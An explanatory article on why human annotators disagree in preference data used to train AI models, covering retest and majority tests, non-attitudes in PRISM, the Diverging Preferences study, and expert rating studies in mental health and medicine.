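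Labelers' standards can drift over a project that lasts for months, especially when new labelers keep joining. To detect this, the team included the same kind of comparison in most batches, between a human-written summary and one from a model trained only on human-written summaries. If standards had shifted, the share of labelers who preferred the model's summary should have changed, but it stayed roughly constant.

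This check is cheap, but it can miss changes in how labelers judge summaries. Half the labelers could become stricter about accuracy and the other half more lenient without changing the overall share. The share would also stay the same if labelers changed their minds about a quality that both kinds of summary have equally. Giving each labeler some old comparisons again would detect both changes, but the project would have to pay again for labels it already has.

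The team also tried removing weak labels from the data, and found that this generally made the reward model less accurate. It tried two filters:

- Using researchers' labels, it found the level of confidence above which each labeler's choices would match the researchers' 80% of the time on average. Labels below that level were less useful for training the reward model, but including them was still better than leaving them out.
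- It left out labelers with lower agreement rates, which didn't help either.

This makes sense if the weak labels contained random mistakes. As a rough rule, a label's value for learning a preference grows with the square of its margin over guessing. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right), a label that is right 77% of the time has a margin of 0.54, and one that is right 65% of the time has a margin of 0.30. The squares are 0.29 and 0.09, so the weaker label still has some value, about a third as much as the stronger one.

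Screening can still be useful. The labelers in this dataset had already met the minimum agreement rate, and the team had dismissed the worst of them, so a filter had few bad labels left to remove. The argument also applies only to random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons. If labelers share a shortcut, their labels all err in the same direction, and the reward model will learn the shortcut however much data it gets.

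### Screened and unscreened labelers in 2022

OpenAI used a similar procedure for InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow users' instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to compare answers to many kinds of request, from brainstorming to questions about code. Labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time instead of choosing between two. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so labelers produced many more comparisons for each request they read.

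Before hiring candidates, the team checked how often they agreed with researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers, with a loose cutoff of 75% for both. It also scored the answers they wrote to sensitive requests and asked them which topics or cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about.

The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5 of the time. A second group, which came from the same companies but took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% ± 1.3 of the time. Corrected for random agreement, the figures are 0.45 and 0.55. Given the margins of error, the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

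This result shows that labelers can reach 77% agreement without a screening test, but it doesn't show that screening lowers agreement. The second group helped test the finished models, which may have meant comparing good answers with plainly bad ones. The rules also differed, since labelers had to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. In addition, the screening was designed to find people who noticed offensive or harmful content and agreed with the researchers, not people who agreed with each other. A group that notices more possible problems may well have more to disagree about.

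The two groups also seem to have wanted similar things, since both preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. In another test, the researchers divided the screened labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6%. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to labelers outside their training data, though all the labelers had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions.

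Agreement with researchers is a weaker test of quality for a general assistant than for summaries. Stiennon and colleagues warned that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard when people disagree about how a model should behave, and said that the people affected should help define good behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues later acknowledged that their models learned the preferences of a small group of contractors and of the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions.

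OpenAI's researchers also collected only one label for most comparisons, to save money, so their data can't show which of those comparisons divided people. Some later projects paid for more labels per comparison. HREF, the benchmark whose annotators had to pass an easy test, collected four judgments on each pair. Its dataset is far smaller than OpenAI's, but it shows which pairs split careful people and which produced a single dissenter.

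## Estimating how much disagreement a better procedure could remove

In the final tests of OpenAI's 2020 project, two labelers agreed on 73% of comparisons. These labelers had training, feedback and hourly pay, so it is tempting to treat the other 27% as honest differences of opinion. The rate alone can't show that, because at least three very different situations would produce it:

- Slips: everyone would reach the same verdict after careful thought, but each person gives the wrong answer 16% of the time.
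- Coin flips: 46% of the pairs have an obvious winner, and people choose at random on the other 54%.
- Firm views: on every pair, 84% of people firmly prefer one answer and 16% firmly prefer the other.

With slips, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. With firm views, they agree when both belong to the larger group or both to the smaller one. The sum is the same:

0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

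With coin flips, they agree on all the obvious pairs and half the others:

0.46 + (0.54 × 0.5) = 0.73

If annotators disagree because of slips, more careful work could in principle raise agreement to 100%. More care won't reduce disagreement when they choose at random or hold firm views. A rule could still make them agree in both cases, but only by deciding the answer for them.

### The retest and majority tests

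Suppose annotators judge the same pairs again a few weeks later, when they have forgotten their earlier answers. Those with firm views will give nearly the same answers again. Those who make occasional mistakes will make them on different pairs, so they will agree with themselves only as often as they agree with each other. The same is true of those who choose at random.

The other test needs four labels per pair. The team takes the majority of three and measures how often it matches the fourth. If each person slips 16% of the time, the majority is right with probability

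0.84³ + (3 × 0.84² × 0.16) ≈ 0.93

and it matches the fourth person, who is right 84% of the time, with probability

(0.93 × 0.84) + (0.07 × 0.16) ≈ 0.79

The result is the same if people hold firm views, because the majority of three people drawn at random will side with the more popular answer 93% of the time. But if people are flipping coins, agreement stays at 73%, because the majority of three coin tosses is as random as a single toss.

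| | Slips | Coin flips | Firm views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two people | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Retest agreement | 73% | 73% | Near 100% |
| Majority of three against a fourth person | 79% | 73% | 79% |

A team needs both tests to tell the three explanations apart. Stable averages can't replace the tests, because enough labels will produce stable averages under any of the explanations. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, estimated overall preferences from random halves of its data, and the estimates matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975.

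### Two retests with opposite results

Retests of preference comparisons are rare, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small one. People compared two chatbot answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Slight preferences may be closer to random, which would explain the difference, but with so few pairs it could easily be due to chance.

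The 68% figure is uncertain by at least 10 points either way. It also slightly understates consistency, because "about the same" was an option and apparently counted as a change of mind. Even so, it is well below 100%, and firm views can't explain most of that inconsistency. These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they couldn't have misunderstood someone else's standard, and the researchers had chosen pairs that differed substantially.

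*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports nearly the opposite result for similarity ratings. Annotators disagreed with each other, but each was consistent when repeating a rating, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale. The right explanation for disagreement therefore depends on the task, so a team can't use a retest figure from somebody else's task.

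### How much more care could add

A team that has both agreement rates can estimate how much it would gain by eliminating slips. Slips pull agreement between annotators (A) and retest agreement (R) towards 50% by the same proportion, so dividing one by the other cancels their effect:

agreement without slips = ½ + ½ × (2A − 1) / (2R − 1)

Suppose A is 73% and R is 85%. Then (2A − 1) is 0.46 and (2R − 1) is 0.70, and the estimated agreement with perfect care is about 83%. Perfect care would remove 10 of the 27 points of disagreement, and lasting differences between people would account for the other 17.

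The formula assumes that all the inconsistency comes from slips and that people slip equally often on every pair. If the inconsistent answers are random choices instead, more care would not increase agreement, so the 10 points are better read as a rough upper limit. But if people remember their earlier answers, R rises and the possible gain looks too small.

The formula covers only what more care could achieve. A clearer rule might achieve more, since a consistent misreading also produces a high R.

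### What OpenAI's majority labels suggest

Stiennon and colleagues ran a version of the majority test. Combining three labelers' choices raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If researchers and labelers behave alike, the 72% rate implies that each person slips or holds a firm minority view about 17% of the time. In either case, combining three choices should raise agreement to 78%. If the disagreement came from coin flips, agreement should not rise.

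Coin flips therefore can't be the whole explanation, but they could still be a large part of it. If people chose at random on 19% of the pairs and slipped 13% of the time on the rest, the model would predict exactly 77%. The 19% estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the result. If the majority had matched the researchers 78% of the time, the share of coin flips would be about 3%, and at 76% it would be 31%. The 77% is rounded and reported without a margin of error, so it hardly narrows the range of possible shares.

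Leaving out comparisons on which someone had no preference had probably also removed many of the coin flips before the test began.

We also can't tell from the result which disagreements were slips and which were firm views. A labeler who always wanted fuller summaries would be outvoted by the other two, just as a tired labeler would. Real data surely contain all three. Asking the same labelers to judge a few hundred of the pairs again would have been far more informative, because it would at least have shown how much of the disagreement was lasting.

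### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Some random answers may come from people who have no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is common in the data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training AI systems on human preferences. They draw on a long line of survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

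Ghafouri and colleagues take their main evidence from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people held conversations with AI models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of very similar prompts from the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

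That figure needs care because nearly all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, the person may have given different scores because the answers differed. The paper's robustness check, at the same similarity threshold, gives 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The pairs were evidently selected differently for the two counts. The larger count may include many different answers to one prompt, since PRISM showed people up to four answers at a time and asked them to score each.

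The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and sorted them by likely cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A refusal to take sides on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
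| Confusion or inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

In the Kanye West example, a person might find the answer balanced at one moment and evasive at another. Their score then depends on which thought comes first, so it reflects some of what they value but not a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are.

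### Carelessness as an alternative

Carelessness could explain many of these cases just as well. Ghafouri and colleagues generally classed a case as a non-attitude when the answer was plainly good or bad and they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. Someone who moved the slider without reading would leave the same record. The researchers recognised inattention in four cases, but only because a high score for an obviously broken answer made no sense, and a careless score for a greeting doesn't stand out like that.

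The design of PRISM gives another reason for doubt. After the first turn of a conversation, people rated two answers from the same model together. Short replies like "You're welcome" can easily come out identical, so some of the 44 cases may be two scores given within seconds, not a change of mind over time. (The greeting with three scores must have come up more than once.)

Four of the seven cases in the paper's fullest list of examples include a score of exactly 50. The slider showed no numbers, so people are unlikely to have moved it to exactly 50 that often. If the slider started in the middle, some people may have left it there.

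Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items, but they give no figures. They also point out that inconsistency varies with the type of content. This is weak support in PRISM, because they used content type as one of the criteria for classifying the cases.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, is more convincing. About 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100, and three pairs of prompts made roughly the same request in different words:

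| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

If people had been clicking at random, they should have been about equally inconsistent on all three pairs. Only 5% were inconsistent on the first pair, which suggests that few clicked at random. The average fell by 15 points on the reactor prompts, so the wording (or a real difference between the requests) shifted many people's answers in the same direction. The averages for the app prompts are almost equal, which suggests that individuals answered inconsistently rather than shifting together. But people may read technical text less carefully than a question about executives, so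 carelessness on the technical prompts remains possible.

Rewording doesn't always have so much influence. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had ten freelancers with strong track records score answers under paraphrased versions of the same instructions, and reports a kappa of 0.80 for their robustness to the paraphrasing. The comparison with PluriHarms is loose, because there the wording of the items changed, not that of the instructions.

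Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency can't be mere noise, because the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower. In simulated panels of five, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But careless ratings near the middle of the scale would also lower the average for prompts that most people consider very harmful. This part of the study also measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, so an annotator who carefully separated mild requests from serious ones could look less consistent than one who rated the whole theme as harmful.

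These data suggest that people often give unstable scores, but the data can't show how often the reason is a missing preference. A team could test this more directly in its own project with gold items, bonuses for care and a "no real preference" button. Careless people will also fail gold items, while people without a preference should pass them and be inconsistent only when the answers are about equally good. Bonuses should make careless people more consistent but have no effect on people without a preference. Those people should use the button if they trust that it won't count against them.

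Annotators' reading behavior suggests that their indecision is real. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded annotators' reading as they compared two answers. Those who switched between the answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, which skimming doesn't easily explain, but re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed. Close pairs probably cause both the switching and the disagreement, as the coin-flip explanation would predict.

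### An experiment that separates the causes

A team that wants to know what a new procedure would remove can combine these tests in one experiment:

1. It assigns annotators at random to the old procedure or the new one, with at least a dozen in each group. The difference in agreement between the groups is then the effect of the new procedure as a whole. The team has to split people and not items, because nobody can unlearn a guideline between one item and the next.
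2. Both groups label the same fresh pairs, drawn at random from the project's pool. Nobody has used these pairs to write the guidelines or train annotators.
3. At least four people in each group label every pair. This allows the majority test, which shows how much of the disagreement looks like coin flips.
4. Each annotator judges some pairs again several days later, with the answers in swapped positions. Retest agreement separates lasting differences from unsteady choices. If the team also worries about tiredness, it can place the repeats as in the fatigue test.
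5. On a sample of pairs, annotators explain their choice after making it. Their reasons help to separate misread guidelines from different priorities.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* shows why the fresh pairs matter. In the 2025 study, annotators scored how subjective texts were, then rescored 250 of them. At first, no two annotators had a correlation above 0.25. The second time, two annotators reached 0.678, higher than either one's correlation with their own first scores (0.579 and 0.419). This increase may overstate the improvement, because the 250 texts included some on which the annotators had originally been more than 50 points apart, and gaps that extreme tend to shrink on a second measurement anyway.

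Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough for a pooled estimate but too few to judge individuals, since someone whose true retest agreement is 73% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 90% on 20 repeats.

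*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* proposes an alternative that avoids the problem of memory. The annotator compares A with B, B with C, and A with C. An annotator who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has contradicted themselves without seeing any pair twice. However, the check misses a lot of inconsistency, because even an annotator who tosses a coin for all three comparisons will produce such a circle only a quarter of the time.

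Annotators' explanations are useful because labels don't always show what people were judging. Two studies looked at explanations in natural language inference, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that people who disagreed were often answering different questions about the text. In about 13% of the data, people gave the same label but understood the text differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators whose explanations fell into the same category usually gave the same label.

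Asking annotators to tick reasons from a short list is less informative. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, annotators chose from five options, such as "more helpful" and "more concise", and the link between their choices and agreement was not quite statistically significant. People can also invent a reason after the fact, so a retest is better evidence that a preference is stable.

Suppose agreement under the old procedure is 73%. The table shows two possible results for the new procedure. The last row comes from the formula for agreement without slips.

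| | Old procedure | New procedure, result A | New procedure, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Retest agreement | 82% | 92% | 82% |
| Estimated agreement without slips | 86% | 85% | 95% |

Agreement rises by six points in both results. In result A, each annotator has become more consistent, but the underlying differences between annotators are as large as before, as one would expect from shorter sessions or better pay. In result B, annotators are individually no more consistent than before, but their standards are more alike, as one would expect from new guidelines.

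Result B could mean that the guidelines cleared up a misunderstanding or that they imposed an answer. To find out which, the team should compare the two groups' majority labels and read the annotators' reasons. If annotators under the old procedure explain that they thought missing background made an answer less "accurate", they had misunderstood the question. If they say they just prefer a fuller answer, and the new group says it chose the shorter one because of the guidelines, the guidelines have overridden a preference.

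The team needs roughly 800 pairs per group, with two labels per pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 73% to 79%. Extra labels per pair reduce that number, while differences between annotators increase it.

Even a clear result gives only a minimum for how much of the disagreement is procedural. If the new procedure removes six of the 27 points of disagreement by preventing misunderstandings and slips, at least six were procedural, but a third procedure might remove more.

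## What the remaining disagreement in preference data consists of

Preference datasets rarely come with an experiment like that, so researchers usually have to work out afterwards why annotators disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for two public datasets in *Diverging Preferences* and concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Their data are useful but don't fully support that conclusion.

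### Two datasets with several labels per pair

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of AI answers. Four annotators from Prolific judged each pair. They either called a tie or chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators from Scale AI scored both answers in each pair for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between the scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

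They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. For example, if two annotators slightly prefer the short answer about the deposit and two slightly prefer the long one, the pair doesn't count as diverging. It would if one of the four changed "slightly" to "significantly".

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
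| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences for both answers | 11% | 15% |
| Kappa, with larger gaps counted as worse | 0.268 | 0.389 |

With four annotators per pair, occasional mistakes could produce a 39% disagreement rate. Suppose every pair had an obvious winner and each annotator independently chose wrong 12% of the time. All four would pick the winner on about 60% of pairs (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60), and nearly all the others would have at least one dissenter. This calculation ignores ties and the strength of preferences, but it shows that the rate alone is weak evidence of the cause.

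*HelpSteer2* (2024) reports much better agreement. The kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, including how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. But the team also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others, and kept only the three annotations that agreed most, out of up to five. That last step can produce agreement even when ratings are random. If five people each toss a coin, at least three of the coins must match, so the three that agree most will always agree perfectly. We therefore can't tell how much the clearer guidelines helped. Zhang and colleagues included the annotations that the team had discarded, which probably partly explains their lower kappa.

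### The causes that coders found

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and grouped the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to test how well they agreed. The table shows eight of the categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair could have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
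|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two layouts for a comparison of regional hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
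| One answer refuses and the other complies | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | An answer that names the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

The other two categories were safety concerns (16% of the MultiPref pairs and none of the HelpSteer2 pairs) and the limits of what a model can do (4% of the pairs in each dataset).

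The coders agreed only moderately. Under a strict measure that counted two coders as agreeing only if they listed exactly the same causes, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With credit for partial overlap, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. The shares therefore depend somewhat on who did the coding.

These figures are also imprecise. The paper doesn't identify the sample behind them, but 19 of the 20 are even numbers, as percentages of 50 pairs would be. If the sample was 50 pairs, the margin of error on the 38% is about 13 points either way.

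### Whether these causes rule out mistakes

Zhang and colleagues say that factors such as length, technical depth and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Xu, Santosh and Plank, in the position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, restate this as fewer than 25% being pure annotation error. But none of the ten categories covers annotators' errors, because the errors in the table are in the answers. The coders couldn't tell whether an annotator had missed an error in an answer or had noticed it and thought it unimportant. They would also have attributed a mistaken click to whatever difference they noticed between the two answers.

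Finding a sensible reason for a choice doesn't prove that the annotator chose for that reason. The annotator may have picked the 53-word answer about the necklace because they like short answers, or because they were tired and the other answer was long.

The study also needed to compare the diverging pairs with pairs on which annotators agreed, because most AI answers differ somewhat in length or layout. If coders found a notable difference in length in 40% of the agreed pairs too, length would not explain the disagreement. A team could check this by mixing diverging and agreed pairs, hiding the votes, and asking coders to guess which pairs divided annotators and why. Retesting the original annotators would be better still, but Zhang and colleagues report no retest.

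Another result in the paper does suggest that carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and used them to find the diverging pairs from the text alone. Given one diverging pair and one other pair, the best models identified the diverging one about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. If annotators had made careless mistakes equally often on every pair, the text would not have helped the models do better than 50%.

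This is a weak signal, though, and annotators probably also make more mistakes on some answers, such as long or technical ones. Some of the disagreement clearly depends on what the answers contain, but we can't tell how much of it comes from firm preferences.

### Disagreements that a rule could settle

Even if every annotator had a good reason for their choice, much of the disagreement could still come from questions the guidelines left open. A team could tell annotators to prefer the shortest complete answer, ignore headings and bullet points, and judge responses to an unclear prompt by its most likely meaning. Annotators would then agree more often.

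One could object that such a rule favors one group of users over another without resolving the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues similarly worry that reward models will teach AI systems to serve only one kind of user.

I find this reply convincing for length. Users do want responses of different lengths, and the team would agree only because it had stipulated an answer. But a team that takes a majority vote makes the same choice without writing it down.

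The reply is weaker for disagreements about unclear prompts and technical depth. The person who asked about Schrödinger's cat had some idea of how much physics they knew, but the annotators had to guess. Two annotators with identical tastes could disagree because one pictured a curious teenager and the other a physics student. In that case, giving them the missing information about the user doesn't favour anybody.

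### Three psychiatrists with the same rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the prompts, which described problems from ADHD to suicidal thoughts at three levels of severity. The psychiatrists had 4 to 13 years of clinical experience. One treated children and adolescents, one adults and one both.

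The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a rubric that described every point on each scale. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, making practice ratings and discussing their differences. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written each answer.

Agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation between individual psychiatrists was highest for active listening, at 0.295, and lowest, at 0.087, for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly an answer explains the AI's limits and when to get professional help.

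Agreement also varied by subject. This table shows the average deviation between the psychiatrists' ratings, in points on the five-point scale.

| Risk the answer might pose | Average deviation |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Encouraging avoidance (anxiety) | 0.492 |
| Punishing ADHD behaviours | 0.461 |

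Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects, naming suicide and self-harm, although hallucinations rank slightly higher in their own figures. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.14 of a point.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different clinical priorities:

| Psychiatrist | Main concern | Average rating for boundaries |
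|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the answer could hurt someone | 3.82 |
| B | Whether it would lead the person to seek help | 3.54 |
| C | Whether it suited the person's culture and stage of development | 2.13 |

Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that rater A gave a 4. Alpha for this factor was −0.203. Alpha can be negative when raters differ by a consistent amount. For example, if one person always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2, their alpha is close to −1.

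Tiredness or random clicking can't produce such a regular pattern, so even without a retest there is little doubt that A and C applied different standards. C reported giving high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI, not a professional. A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. This is better evidence than Zhang's coding because the raters explained their own ratings, and C's stated rule fits C's ratings.

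### How much of the psychiatrists' disagreement was procedural

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better calibration could not have resolved the disagreement, because it came from conflicting values. But the rubric may have caused some of it. An answer gets a 2 for boundaries if it has "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 for "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". An answer that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and suggests seeing a doctor matches half of each description, so A and C may have followed different halves.

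The team could have split the factor by asking separately whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional care when needed. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on both almost every time. A and C might still disagree about whether an AI has to give a disclaimer, but anyone using the data would see exactly what they disagreed about.

A full calibration round would probably have caught this problem, because someone who rates nearly every answer a 2 stands out within the first 20. The psychiatrists had only one session, and Jafari and colleagues report no agreement figures from a fresh batch after it. They argue that more calibration might have produced conformity, which is a reasonable worry when raters are judging what an AI should disclose, but not when they are learning what a 2 means.

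The harm ratings have a more basic problem, because the paper's text and its printed rubric give the scale opposite directions. Jafari and colleagues treat high scores as more harmful and conclude that C found the answers both more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. In the printed rubric, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood would make C the least worried about harm. The claim that C's ratings form one coherent outlook depends on whether the text or the rubric is correct.

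The study also has only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't show whether A, B and C represent three schools of thought or just three individuals.

### Physicians judging single criteria

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, had physicians answer a narrower question, which was whether an AI's answer met one particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so guessing at that rate would produce about 65% agreement. Their agreement after correcting for chance was therefore only about 0.36.

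Differences in the physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The physicians may still have applied different standards, because two physicians who are strict about different things can be equally strict overall. The psychiatrists differed much more in overall strictness, perhaps because a five-point scale leaves more room for personal standards than a yes-or-no criterion.

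In a separate process, physicians had classified the uncertainty in some of the prompts. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the prompt left something out or was badly worded, but no more often when the medicine was uncertain. This fits the idea that annotators fill the gaps by picturing different users. As Psychiatrist B told Jafari and colleagues, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

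The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, but that figure measures how well the type predicts disagreement in individual cases, not how much disagreement a team could remove. If clearer prompts reduced the 28.0% disagreement rate to 13.3%, disagreement across all 8,526 cases would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, or by about 30%.

That estimate is optimistic. The comparison didn't control for which criteria physicians were grading, so the criteria for the unclear prompts may have been harder. Nobody rewrote the unclear prompts to see whether disagreement fell. 94% of HealthBench cases had only two graders, and no physician judged a case twice, so the data can't separate one-off mistakes from lasting differences between physicians.

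### Settling on one label

Teams that have improved their procedure still have to decide what to do with items that annotators disagree on. Many choose one label by majority vote or adjudication. This works well for questions with a correct answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), for example, combining several physicians' judgments resolved most labels. A company also needs a single label for each item if it has to enforce one policy.

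The drawback of majority labels is that they hide both the minority's view and the fact that annotators disagreed. Judgments of no preference can be lost too. *ResponseRank* (2025), which tested reward models against MultiPref's majority labels, ignored ties in both training and testing, although they made up about 26% of annotations.

Averaging can produce a judgment that no annotator made. If psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which in the rubric means the answer has a partial disclaimer but is slightly too directive.

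Systems that score AI answers can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores the answers. On 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the scoring model always favoured compliance. On six others, an AI system asked the user to clarify an unclear prompt, and its answer lost five times. A developer who relied on these scores would favour systems that don't ask for clarification, although many users might want them to.

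### Keeping the distribution

Xu, Santosh and Plank want datasets to keep every annotator's label. They argue that diversity of views is valuable in itself (the "Selbstzweck" of their title), not just as a way to build better models. Where a system has to make one decision, they suggest following courts, which issue a single ruling but record dissents. Jafari and colleagues would also have experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating, so that users of the data know the outlook behind each rating.

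The reward models that Zhang and colleagues built show how training can use this information. One of them gives each answer an average score and a spread, and treats a gap of less than half a point as a tie. Suppose the short answer about the deposit scores 0.2 points higher than the long one on average, and the two scores vary independently. The spread, measured as a standard deviation, makes a big difference to what the model predicts:

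| Spread of each answer's score | Prefer the short answer | No preference | Prefer the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 85% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 42% | 27% | 31% |

Hardly anyone minds which answer they get in the first case, while in the second most people do, and they want different things. An ordinary reward model would give the same gap of 0.2 in both cases. Keeping the spread also didn't reduce accuracy. The model correctly predicted annotators' choices on MultiPref 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the best ordinary model.

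However, the distribution includes mistakes as well as opinions, and Xu, Santosh and Plank acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Estimating the distribution also takes many labels. If 60% of users prefer the short answer, four annotators will split evenly 35% of the time and favour the long answer 18% of the time.

Knowing that users are divided isn't enough to decide which answer an AI system should give a particular tenant either. The tenant's background may not help much, since Xu and Jurgens report that demographic traits don't consistently explain how people label less socially charged material.

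### Narrowing the question

A team can also ask questions that people are more likely to agree on. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rated 60 emotional-support responses from AI on three specific qualities. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing the user, 0.69 for reframing the problem and 0.40 for endorsing the user's view. The first two scores are far higher than any among the psychiatrists, though the studies used different responses and agreement measures.

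Teams can narrow the rating scale as well as the question. *CQA-Eval* (2025) merged "agree" and "partially agree" in its ratings of clinical answers because the distinction added variability but no value. The merged labels no longer separate good answers from passable ones, just as Poesio and Vieira's labels lost a distinction when they merged categories.

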